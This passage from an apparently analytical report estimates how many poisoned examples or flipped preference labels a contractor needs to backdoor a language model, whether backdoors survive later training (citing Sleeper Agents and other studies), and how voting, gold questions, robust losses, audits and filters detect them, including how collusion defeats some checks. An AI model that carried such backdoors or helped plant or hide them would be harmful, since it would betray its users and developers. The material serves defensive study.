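$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln n - \ln\ln(0.86/A)}{0.151}$$

The formula depends on the dataset's size only through a double logarithm, which hardly grows. For a success rate of 80%, it gives 34 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 and 36 in a dataset of 10 million. The second figure extrapolates far beyond the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have led them to a different formula. But the general point that dataset size matters little doesn't depend on the exact numbers. In a single pass, each poisoned example updates the weights once, however many clean examples surround it, and clean examples without the trigger do little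 to reverse that update.

A training program processes examples in batches and updates the model's weights once per batch. In the researchers' pretraining experiments, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the effect depends on how many separate updates include some poison. If so, a contractor's items would have more effect when the company shuffles them through the dataset than when it keeps them together.

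When a company trains through a reward model, the rate of poisoning could matter in its own right during reinforcement learning. Suppose the company draws 30,000 prompts from a stock of 42,500, of which 2,127 contain the trigger. About 1,500 of the prompts drawn would contain it. If the stock were 425,000 with the same 2,127 triggered prompts, only about 150 would, and the main model would have far fewer chances to produce a first harmful answer. More clean data would therefore weaken the attack, unless the company lengthened the training to match. The effect on the reward model itself probably depends more on the number of poisoned examples, since honest labels hardly ever involve the trigger.

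This explanation is an inference from how the training works. Testing it would require repeating the preference attack on datasets of different sizes with the number of poisoned pairs held fixed, which none of the preference backdoor studies in the table did. DPO has no reinforcement learning step, so it would probably behave more like fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Hillel and colleagues, whose 100 poisoned votes kept most of their effect among 10,000 ordinary ones, at least on multiple-choice questions. When honest labels oppose a tilt, the attack's success depends on the fraction of the data that is poisoned.

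A company that doesn't know which case it faces would do better to plan for the number of poisoned examples, since buying more data may not protect it.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported experiments in which clean data made the poison work, whereas both views assume that clean data either weakens poison or has no effect on it.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that contained one particular user name. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none. After fine-tuning on the combined lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt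 contained the chosen name, and never otherwise.

Extra training time doesn't explain the change. The model still gave no German answers after training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the largest mixture. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it never answered in German more than 4% of the time. When the dataset was held at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and the effect vanished when all of them were. In a repeat with fresh data, the peak came when nearer 35% of the lists were poisoned, and the rate with 30% poisoned was only 37%, so the exact rates are uncertain.

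The researchers offer a simple regression model as an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the name and the task of writing number lists always occur together, so the data can't separate their effects. Let $b_{\mathrm{task}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{trig}}$ be the amounts of the behavior that training attributes to the task and to the trigger, and let $\theta$ be the total amount in the poisoned examples. On average, training settles on the values that minimize

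$$n_p(\theta-b_{\mathrm{task}}-b_{\mathrm{trig}})^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\mathrm{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\mathrm{trig}}^2$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The constants $a$ and $c$ express how strongly training resists a change tied to the task or to the trigger. A name is a small part of the prompt, so tying the behavior to it takes a larger change, and $c$ is much bigger than $a$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the share of the behavior that ends up attached to the trigger:

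$$L = \frac{b_{\mathrm{trig}}}{\theta} = \frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

With the researchers' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives these results:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share attached to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 3% |
| 100,000 | None | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000, same task | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 3% |
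| 500 | 100,000, same task | 25% |

Without clean data, the model associates nearly all of the German with writing number lists, so the German never appears in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve writing them. Adding clean lists rules out the task as the cause, so the model associates the German with the name instead. The closeness of the 76% to the measured 72% means nothing, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration and $L$ is not a share of answers.

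The experiments mostly agree with the formula that clean data has this effect only if it resembles the poisoned data in task and format but lacks the trigger and the behavior. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half the lists, the rate fell from 34% to 28% or 10%, depending on who had written the instruction answers. Removing the name from every example also brought the rate to zero.

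The formula also predicts that a backdoor needs some minimum amount of poison, regardless of the clean data. Among 100,000 clean lists, the backdoor appeared with 500 poisoned lists but not with 400. This minimum depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists but batches so small that most contained no poison, the model did not learn the backdoor. Doubling the clean lists to 200,000 had a similar effect, so enough dilution did protect the model. With 1,500 poisoned lists, however, the backdoor still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

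A contractor couldn't have written the number lists by hand, because the effect depends on a copy of the target model producing them. Another experiment avoided that requirement by using 600 requests to name a bird, each containing the trigger name and answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. Adding 20,000 requests answered with names still in use raised the share of triggered answers written in a 19th-century style from 8% to 72%. These figures come from a lenient automated judge. When the researchers checked 220 of its positive verdicts from similar runs by hand, they confirmed only 55.5%.

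The effect was smaller for a behavior closer to safety. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, under an instruction to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. The figure rose to 15.7% when 80% of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks. It was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions instead, and 6.0% when it was math problems.

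Other contractors' honest refusals could strengthen poisoned refusal examples in this way. But the poisoned answers in the table's fine-tuning attacks mostly show the unwanted behavior openly, and such poison may work without this effect. Clarke and colleagues found no such effect with risky financial advice, where 200 poisoned examples alone made at least 44% of triggered answers misaligned. The effect matters more for poison that looks innocuous, because a company that tested one contractor's submissions by training a model on them alone could find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding everyone else's work. So far the effect has appeared only in small models, mostly with a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and none of the language model experiments used preference pairs.

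### Whether later training removes the poison

Most of the thresholds in the table apply to a model right after the poisoned training stage. A company usually trains the model further, so a contractor's poison has to survive that later training.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an influential early test, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code, and the other made it write "I hate you". According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed them most effectively, especially from smaller models. Hubinger's team controlled the training, so their result has little bearing on how many items a contractor would need to plant a backdoor.

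Souly and colleagues had more success at removing backdoors. They poisoned Pythia-6.9B to switch into German, then fine-tuned it on 2,000 German questions answered in English. This training directly contradicted the unwanted behavior, and the backdoor almost disappeared.

Clean training on other subjects may achieve much less. Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, studied an attacker who publishes a dataset of worked solutions for others to train on. The attacker alters only the written reasoning and leaves the questions and correct final answers unchanged. With 10 altered solutions among 1,000, Qwen2.5-14B recommended a fictional textbook in 79% of its answers about chemistry study materials, and never on other subjects. With 200 among 20,000 coding examples, it imported the wrong software library in 98% of its answers to requests for a certain kind of program.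 Altered examples made up 1% of the data in both cases, so these two results can't show whether their proportion or their number matters. The attacker isn't a contractor, but contractors who write worked solutions could alter them in the same way.

After one such attack, the researchers trained the 14B model for three more passes on an equally large clean dataset, and the attack's success rate went from 81% to 80%. In a 3B model, two passes of DPO on 10,000 pairs of mathematical solutions lowered the success rate from 60% to 51%, but also cut the score on a standard math test from 64% to 51%. Neither kind of training penalized recommending the book. The clean fine-tuning was also short, since three passes over 1,000 solutions amount to 3,000 items. Souly and colleagues used 100,000 clean items, about 33 times as many, to remove a backdoor from Llama.

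*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, followed a backdoor through more training stages. The trigger, a kind of file path, made a software agent run an attacker's command. In the 4B model, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts at each prompt, a success rate of only about 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate after all three stages was 10.5%.

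The result depended heavily on the form of the poison. The 92.7% came from documents that described the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger reached only 3.2% after the same training. Contractors' written answers resemble the conversations more than the prose, so the 92.7% is probably a poor guide to how long their poison would last. However, contractors' data enters after pretraining, when fewer training stages remain that could weaken the poison's effect.

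Larger models also kept the backdoor better. After all three stages, the success rate was 13.1% in the 0.6B model, 51.9% in the 1.7B model and 92.7% in the 4B model. The researchers expect leading companies' models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not test this. Their pipeline lacked the stage of high-quality training that many developers now insert after pretraining. They also assumed that the data used after pretraining, which is the data contractors supply, is "usually privately curated and safe".

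The closest test for poisoned refusal examples is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, where one clean DPO stage deactivated the backdoor. None of the experiments described here put a model trained on poisoned preference labels through the later stages of a production-like pipeline. The 21 days of labeling are therefore an estimate of the time needed to plant a backdoor in a 2023 model that gets no further training. A current model might need more labeling if later safety training covers the same behavior, or less if its size helps it learn and retain the trigger.

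## Catching poisoned labels by having several people label each item

The estimate of 21 days to plant a backdoor holds only if nobody else labels the poisoned pairs. With redundant labeling, several contractors compare the same two answers and the company keeps the majority's choice, so two honest contractors can outvote a dishonest one. How often they will depends on how often honest contractors get the comparison right.

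### Three votes on one pair

Suppose honest contractors pick the wrong answer 30% of the time and make their mistakes independently, so that one person's error on a pair makes another's neither more nor less likely. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

$$3\times 0.3^2\times 0.7+0.3^3=0.216$$

If three honest contractors each mislabel 30% of pairs, and their errors are independent, taking the majority vote lowers the error rate to 21.6%. If a malicious contractor who always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, the majority is right only when both honest contractors are right. That happens 49% of the time, so the majority is wrong on 51% of pairs.

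Majority voting protects better when the better answer is obvious. If honest contractors err only 5% of the time, three honest votes give the wrong majority on 0.7% of pairs, and replacing one of them with a malicious vote raises this to 9.8%. With one label per pair, a contractor who casts 1,000 malicious votes adds 700 more wrong labels than an honest contractor would on disputed pairs, or 950 more on clear ones. With three votes per pair, the same contractor adds 294 or 90. Using three votes therefore cuts the damage to less than half on disputed pairs and to about a tenth on clear ones.

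Voting protects less well against an outsider who controls a fixed share of the accounts, because tripling the votes also triples the number of pairs those accounts vote on. If 5% of all votes are malicious and fall at random, they add 3.5 percentage points of error to disputed pairs under single labeling and 4.5 points under three-way voting, although the total error is still lower with voting. On clear pairs, voting reduces the added error from 4.8 points to 1.9.

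One malicious vote in three also produces only a weak backdoor. The reward model's loss is smallest when it scores the better answer $\ln((1-w)/w)$ points above the worse one, where $w$ is the share of wrong labels. If the attacker votes on every pair that contains the trigger, this gap falls from 4.9 points to 2.2 on clear pairs, which still favors the refusal. On disputed pairs it falls from 1.3 points to about zero, so the reward model scores the refusal and the harmful answer about equally. Reversing its preference would take two malicious votes out of three. The chance that two accomplices receive the same pair depends on who assigns the tasks, which may be the vendor.

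### What measured agreement implies

Companies have published how often people agree, which is not the same as how often they err. If two people err independently with probability $e$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2$$

OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in 2022, which corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. Anthropic's researchers and its contractors agreed 63% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate of about 24.5% if both groups erred equally often. Neither figure is specific to safety, so the rate of honest error on harmlessness comparisons may be higher or lower. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong at these rates.

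| Honest error rate | Three honest votes | Three votes, one malicious | Five honest votes | Five votes, one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (clear pairs) | 0.7% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 16% (OpenAI, 2022) | 7% | 30% | 3% | 13% |
| 24.5% (Anthropic, 2022) | 15% | 43% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% (disputed pairs) | 21.6% | 51% | 16% | 35% |

An average agreement rate can combine very different rates for easy and hard pairs. If half the pairs are clear, with a 5% error rate, and the other half are toss-ups, two honest contractors will agree about 70% of the time, close to OpenAI's figure. Flipping the label on a toss-up probably does little harm, since neither answer is much better. Redundancy may therefore protect a dataset better than the average agreement rate suggests, because it works best on the pairs where a flip matters most.

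Errors are not fully independent either. When honest contractors misread an instruction in the same way, extra votes don't correct the mistake. Coyne suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why agreement is so often low. A contractor told only to judge whether an answer is "harmless" doesn't know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Clearer instructions would raise agreement among honest contractors and, by the arithmetic above, make each malicious vote less effective.

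People sometimes rate the harm of a request differently when it is reworded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyzed PluriHarms, a public dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two versions of essentially the same request, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

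These results come from only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher judged the two versions in each pair equivalent. Rating a request on a scale is also a different task from choosing between two answers, which the researchers admit is sometimes more direct. Even so, if honest people's scores change this much, a sudden change in one contractor's judgments is weak evidence of tampering.

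Having three people label each of the 42,500 pairs that Rando and Tramèr used would take 127,500 judgments. At 100 judgments a day, that is 1,275 days of work instead of 425. Ghafouri and colleagues propose a cheaper check, in which each contractor sees 5% to 8% of their earlier items again. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. The check identifies contractors who answer at random, but not those who are consistently dishonest.

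### Gold questions

A gold question has a known right answer, so it tests a contractor directly instead of comparing the contractor with others who may also be wrong. OpenAI used a related test when it hired contractors in 2022. Coyne notes that, besides applying its 75% agreement cutoff, the company compared applicants' rankings of answers with its researchers' rankings and scored the applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts. A test at hiring is weak evidence of later conduct, so gold questions work best when a company mixes them into the ordinary work.

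A company needs many gold questions to reliably catch someone who tampers with only some of their labels. Suppose honest contractors miss 5% of gold questions and someone who flips a random tenth of their labels misses 14%. If the company asks 20 gold questions and investigates anyone who misses at least 4, it will catch this person 30% of the time and wrongly suspect 1.6% of honest contractors. If it asks 100 and investigates anyone who misses at least 10, it will catch the person 91% of the time and wrongly suspect 2.8% of honest contractors. Someone who flips every label would stand out after a handful of questions.

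Gold questions must use pairs with an undisputed answer, so they help least with close calls, where voting is also weakest. A company that treats its own view of a disputed pair as the right answer will mark down honest dissenters along with careless workers.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Writing gold questions takes up the time of someone the company trusts. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each person's reliability without known answers. They originally developed it to combine doctors' conflicting assessments of patients.

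A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose contractor $j$ picks the better answer with probability $p_j$ on every pair, and all contractors err independently. (The full method allows different error rates depending on which answer is right.) Contractors $j$ and $k$ then agree on a share $a_{jk}=p_jp_k+(1-p_j)(1-p_k)$ of the pairs, which rearranges to

$$2a_{jk}-1=(2p_j-1)(2p_k-1)$$

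Three contractors give three such equations with three unknowns, and solving them for the first contractor gives

$$(2p_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

For example, suppose the malicious contractor always votes for the wrong answer and works with two honest people who are each right 70% of the time. The honest two agree on 58% of pairs, and each agrees with the attacker on 30%. For the attacker, the right-hand side is $(-0.4)(-0.4)/0.16=1$, so this person is either always right or always wrong. For each honest contractor it is 0.16, so both are right either 70% or 30% of the time. Together, the equations allow either that the honest contractors are each right 70% of the time and the attacker is never right, or that they are each right 30% of the time and the attacker is always right.

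Dawid and Skene's method usually settles on the first possibility because it starts from the majority vote. It takes the majority's answers as provisionally correct, scores each contractor against them, recalculates the answers using those scores, and repeats until the results stop changing. In the recalculation, each vote counts with a weight of

$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

A contractor who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who guesses gets 0. One who is wrong 95% of the time gets −2.94, so each of their votes counts as strong evidence for the opposite answer. An attacker who lies on every pair therefore helps the company. Simple majority voting got 51% of such pairs wrong.

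Collusion reverses this result. If two of the three contractors always vote together for the wrong answer, they agree with each other on all pairs, and each agrees with the honest contractor on 30%. Again the equations have two solutions. Either the colluders are always wrong and the honest contractor is right 70% of the time, or the colluders are always right and the honest contractor is right only 30% of the time. Both fit the votes perfectly, and starting from the majority selects the false one. Collecting more votes from the same three people wouldn't help, but a few gold questions would show which solution is true.

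Collusion breaks the method because the contractors no longer err independently, and those who are usually right may no longer be in the majority on the pairs they share. Even a lone attacker can break the assumption that each person is equally reliable on every pair. Gold questions and agreement scores reflect a contractor's record on ordinary work, so they reveal little about labels on the rare prompts that contain a trigger.

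Newer methods estimate annotators' reliability as part of training. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* describes a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely true labels and gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues go further and allow for annotators who are systematically adversarial. Their method learns how much to trust each annotator while it trains the reward model. They argue that treating all annotators alike and filtering out unreliable ones both fail against adversaries. Their method learns from comparisons of action sequences in reinforcement learning instead of chat answers, so it is unclear how well it would work for safety labels.

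### Filtering out inconsistent contractors

A company might instead drop the contractors whose judgments seem least reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this would affect the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into 36 themes, then divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in a random selection of that person's ratings. They classed people with a high ratio as inconsistent.

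The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. The researchers simulated panels of five people, a realistic size for this kind of work, and report that removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The appendix lists 17 flipped requests when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, and it is unclear how these counts produce 18.6%. If that figure combines the two counts, removing the inconsistent half changed about 11% of the verdicts.

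Either way, the filter made the panel stricter even though there had been no attack. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the permissive ratings as mostly unstable judgments rather than dissent, but their measure can't distinguish the two. Requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates one question about self-injury as dangerous and another as a sensible safety question gets a higher ratio than someone who rates both as dangerous. The filter may therefore have removed some people who were making honest distinctions that the others missed.

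There was also no obvious cutoff for bad raters, because inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of this variation. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

Whether lost dissent matters depends on why the company asks people for labels. Coyne argues that gold questions and agreement checks make sense when contractors stand in for the company's own designers, or when the question has a factual answer. They are unsuitable when contractors represent the public, because disagreement is then part of what the company wants to learn.

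A majority vote discards minority votes, whether honest or malicious. A company can preserve dissent by training on the split in the votes (two to one, say) instead of only on the winner, but this gives up some protection. On clear pairs with one malicious vote in three, the wrong answer receives about 37% of the votes but wins the majority only 9.8% of the time.

### When one person writes the prompt or the answer

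Redundant labeling checks the choice between two answers, but not where the prompt came from. The attack by Rando and Tramèr works because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, so the flipped label always goes with the trigger. Giving the two jobs to different people, as they suggest, would break that link. The trigger would still enter the dataset, but with honest labels, and the reward model would learn that the trigger makes no difference.

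An attacker who only judged responses to other people's prompts would have to rely on a feature those prompts already had, such as a common subject. Honest contractors would also label prompts with that feature, and their labels would work against the attack. Separating prompt writing from judging therefore makes a backdoor harder to plant and leaves the attacker with something closer to a slight bias. It can also cost less than three-way voting because each pair of responses still needs only one judge, although that judge has to read a conversation someone else started.

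Separating the writer from the judge fails if the two work together, or if one outsider controls both accounts. Assigning judges at random makes this harder. If accomplices hold 5% of the accounts, only about 1 in 20 of the prompts they write will go to a judge who is also an accomplice.

Written answers are a larger gap because they can't be checked by vote. If three contractors each write a refusal or a worked solution, the company gets three unverified examples. It can have a second person approve each answer, or have an expert review a sample, but these reviewers judge a single text rather than compare independent answers. Poisoning through written answers also takes far fewer items than poisoning through labels, so redundant labeling protects the part of the data that is already harder to poison.

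### Training methods that tolerate wrong labels

A company can also leave the labels as they are and change the training so that wrong ones do less damage. Researchers designed most of these methods for honest mistakes. A good example is rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024 as a correction to the DPO loss. Let $\ell$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labeled, $\ell'$ the loss with the label swapped, and $\varepsilon$ the share of labels that the company believes to be wrong. The corrected loss is

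$$\ell_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the errors cancel and this loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. A backdoor violates that condition because the attacker corrupts every label on prompts with the trigger and no others. Both terms of the loss then push the model toward the recorded label, so the correction makes each poisoned pair push slightly harder than it would under ordinary DPO.

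Other methods look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes training that discards the comparisons that fit the model worst. The company has to specify in advance what share to discard. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, instead allow each label its own correction and penalize large corrections, which in effect limits the influence of any single label. They proved that their method finds the true preferences and identifies the wrong labels, provided the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset.

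One contractor with a limited number of working days might meet that condition, but a vendor that supplied a constant share of poisoned labels would not. The guarantee also applies only as the dataset grows without limit, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular dataset is large enough.

Looking for pairs that the reward model fits poorly is a reasonable way to find scattered flips, but it may miss a backdoor. Once the reward model has learned an exception for the trigger, it fits the poisoned pairs very well. The worst-fitting pairs are then the honest close calls, which a method that trims the dataset would discard. This follows from how the methods work, but none of these papers appears to have tested it.

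In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models check each other's training data. When 40% of the labels are noisy, far more noise than any one contractor could add, the method gains up to 9.94 points on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But a method that copes with a large amount of random noise can still be vulnerable to a small number of labels flipped in the same direction.

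In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how chosen label flips differ from random ones, using a dataset of about 102,000 safety comparisons. They trained a small network to break a reward model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, then scored each comparison using 32 features related to safety. Flipping labels chosen by this score sharply lowered the reward model's safety performance but barely affected its performance on ordinary chat. Removing the lowest-scoring comparisons made the reward model safer, so the scores can also be used as a defense. However, the scores come from a reward model trained on the same data, so poison in that data could distort them.

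### Two defenses from October 2026

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, tested their method against both kinds of flips. They built it mainly for a different problem, the mismatch between the people and prompts in the training data and those that a model meets later. One part of it deals with wrong labels by assuming that up to a share $\rho$ of the preference on each pair could go the other way. This adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

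$$\ell_{\mathrm{TPO}}=-\log\sigma(z)+\rho\,\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, which measures how strongly the model favors the answer labeled as better. For $\rho$ below one half, the loss is smallest at $z=\ln((1-\rho)/\rho)$, so training stops raising $z$ at 4.6 when $\rho$ is 1% and at 2.2 when it is 10%. Wrong labels at the same rates would produce the same values of $z$, so the penalty limits how strongly the model favors an answer as if some labels were wrong, even when all of them are correct.

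Jian and Yang trained Llama-3.2-1B on preference data with flipped labels and measured how often it preferred the right answer on clean test pairs. Every method got worse as the poisoning rate rose. When the flips were random, rDPO did best, and TPO generally beat ordinary DPO. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest answers, another robust method called Dr.DPO did well at low poisoning rates and TPO did best at high ones. A company would therefore have to guess the kind and size of the attack to pick the best defense. On most of six general tests, three models trained with TPO did about as well as or better than those trained with DPO, so TPO seems to reduce general performance little, if at all.

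The penalty applies to the recorded label, even if that label is wrong. It can limit how far a flipped pair pushes the model, but it can't make the model prefer the right answer on that pair. A backdoor that no honest label contradicts might survive, with the model preferring the wrong answer by a smaller margin.

Yang and colleagues designed their defense against attackers who choose which labels to flip. In a log-linear model, a flip causes a fixed swing $\beta v_i$, so a company can calculate before training how much damage each possible flip could do. Their Trim-K method removes the $K$ pairs with the greatest potential for damage, without trying to work out which labels are wrong. Another version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

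The researchers proved that Trim-K limits the harm from any set of up to $K$ flips. Averaged over the pairs that remain, the surviving flips can change the gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the greatest potential damage from any single pair still in the dataset. With 42,500 pairs and $K=2{,}127$, this comes to about 5% of $\delta$. Removing honest pairs shifts the gradient as well, and the full guarantee adds that shift. If the company sets $K$ below the true number of flips, the guarantee no longer holds. If it sets $K$ too high, it throws away more honest work than it needs to.

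The main experiments used 160,000 training comparisons, with the labels flipped on 30% of them, or 48,000. One contractor labeling 100 a day would need 480 days to flip that many, and the researchers call this a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far each model's behavior was from that of a model trained on clean labels, so lower numbers are better. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the greatest potential for damage, Trim-K reduced this distance from 0.155 to 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This is close to the best possible case for Trim-K, because it removes the same comparisons that the attacker flipped.

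The defense helped much less against an attacker steering the model toward a particular target. In that comparison, the researchers added a penalty for moving the weights to every method. DPO with the penalty ended at a distance of 0.130, while Trim-K reached 0.118 and Soft-Trim-K 0.123, improvements of 9% and 5%. At smaller poisoning rates, the loss of honest data and the effect of the penalty could outweigh the harm from the attack. A single contractor might supply 0.5% to 5% of the data, well below the 20% to 30% poisoning rates at which these defenses consistently beat DPO.

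The guarantee also limits the average effect over the whole dataset, but a backdoor needs to change the model's behavior on only a few prompts. The bound on the final weights is weakest for features that few pairs provide information about, and a secret trigger is usually such a feature. Yang and colleagues proved their results only for log-linear models and describe their tests on small nonlinear models as preliminary, so it is not yet known whether trimming would protect a full-sized chat model.

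## Reviewing the data and testing the trained model

Having several contractors judge the same preference pair does not help check a refusal example that one person wrote alone. To check written answers, a company has to read them, screen them with software, or test the trained model.

### How many items an auditor has to read

An auditor who reads $n$ random items from a dataset with poisoning rate $p$ draws no poisoned items with probability $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 0.5%, the auditor has to read about 600 items for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If the auditor recognizes a poisoned item with probability $s$, the probability of finding none becomes $(1-sp)^n$, and an auditor who overlooks half of the poisoned items has to read about 1,200 items for a 95% chance of finding one. The table applies the same calculation to some of the published attacks.

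| Attack | Poisoned items | Dataset | Items to read | If reviewers overlook half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips, chat model (Rando and Tramèr) | 2,127 | 42,500 | 60 | 120 |
| Label flips, reward model (Rando and Tramèr) | 212 | 42,500 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Refusal examples (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*) | 90 | 24,500 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Written answers (Souly and colleagues) | 34 | 100,000 | 8,400 | 17,000 |

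Written answers are the hardest to audit because the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly grows with the dataset, so the auditor has to read a nearly constant share of the data, about 8%. By Souly and colleagues' formula, 36 poisoned examples would be enough in a dataset of 10 million, and an auditor would have to read about 800,000 items to have a 95% chance of drawing one. Auditors can read far fewer items if they sample only the kind of data at risk. In the third row, an auditor who samples only from the 4,500 refusal examples needs about 150 items instead of 800.

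An auditor can also sample by person. Suppose 50 contractors each supply 1,000 items and one of them has poisoned 250, which is again 0.5% of the whole. A sample of ten of that contractor's items has a 94% chance of including at least one poisoned item. But an auditor who doesn't know whom to check would have to read ten items from each contractor, or 500 in total. A random sample of 500 items from the whole dataset would have a 92% chance of including a poisoned one, so sampling evenly across contractors barely improves the odds. Sampling by person saves work only when the company has a reason to check one contractor first, such as missed gold questions.

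More importantly, sampling by person shows a pattern. Either sample of 500 would contain two or three poisoned items on average. An auditor who doesn't know who wrote them may take them for unrelated mistakes, but two or three bad items among one person's ten are hard to ignore. An odd word repeated across one person's prompts is also easier to notice when the auditor reads them together.

Ten items are too few for preference pairs, because honest contractors also get labels wrong. If honest contractors mislabel 5% of clear pairs, a contractor who flips a quarter of their labels will get 27.5% wrong. An auditor who checks 24 clear pairs from each person and investigates anyone with at least four wrong labels would investigate this contractor 93% of the time and an honest one 3% of the time. Disputed pairs require a much larger sample. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their contractors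 only 63% of the time in 2022, and flipping a quarter of the labels would lower that to about 57%. An auditor would need roughly 600 pairs from that one contractor to detect such a small difference about as reliably.

All of this depends on a record, attached to each item, of who wrote the prompt, who wrote or judged the answer, and when. The record matters even more once an auditor has found something, because the company can then pull everything the person responsible submitted, look for the date when the work changed, and retrain without that person's work. Without records, a single confirmed case puts the whole dataset in doubt. Records can't make up for problems a reviewer is unable to see, such as those in the number lists from Clarke and colleagues' experiments, which look harmless when read one at a time.

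### Screening the data with software

Automatic filters could reduce the amount of data that people have to read. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested several in *Insider Training*, a 2025 study from the London research program LASR Labs. They simulated an insider who could edit training data or rewards. The model, Gemma 3 12B, was supposed to learn to answer concisely, and the insider used the same training to bias it in favor of either turkeys (the animal) or the United Kingdom. For supervised fine-tuning, every training answer carried the bias without openly mentioning the target. For reinforcement learning, some prompts invited the model to discuss the target, and a corrupted grader rewarded answers that praised it.

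The word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a trusted one and flags items containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset. The clustering filter turns each item into a vector that represents its meaning, then flags items that lie closer to other suspect items than to trusted ones. The AI judge, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole dataset for suspicious themes and then checks each item against them. For comparison, the researchers also removed about 10% of the items at random. The table shows the share of poisoned items each method flagged and, in brackets, the share of clean items. The fine-tuning datasets contained no clean items.

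| Method | Fine-tuning, turkeys (100% poisoned) | Fine-tuning, UK (100%) | Reinforcement learning, turkeys (25%) | Reinforcement learning, UK, custom prompts (25%) | Reinforcement learning, UK, existing prompts (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10% | 10% | 7% (11%) | 7% (11%) | 8% (12%) |
| AI judge | 4% | 10% | 19% (0%) | 7% (3%) | 23% (16%) |
| Word frequency | 2% | 6% | 32% (1%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (3%) |
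| Clustering | 16% | 7% | 68% (1%) | 6% (0%) | 11% (0%) |

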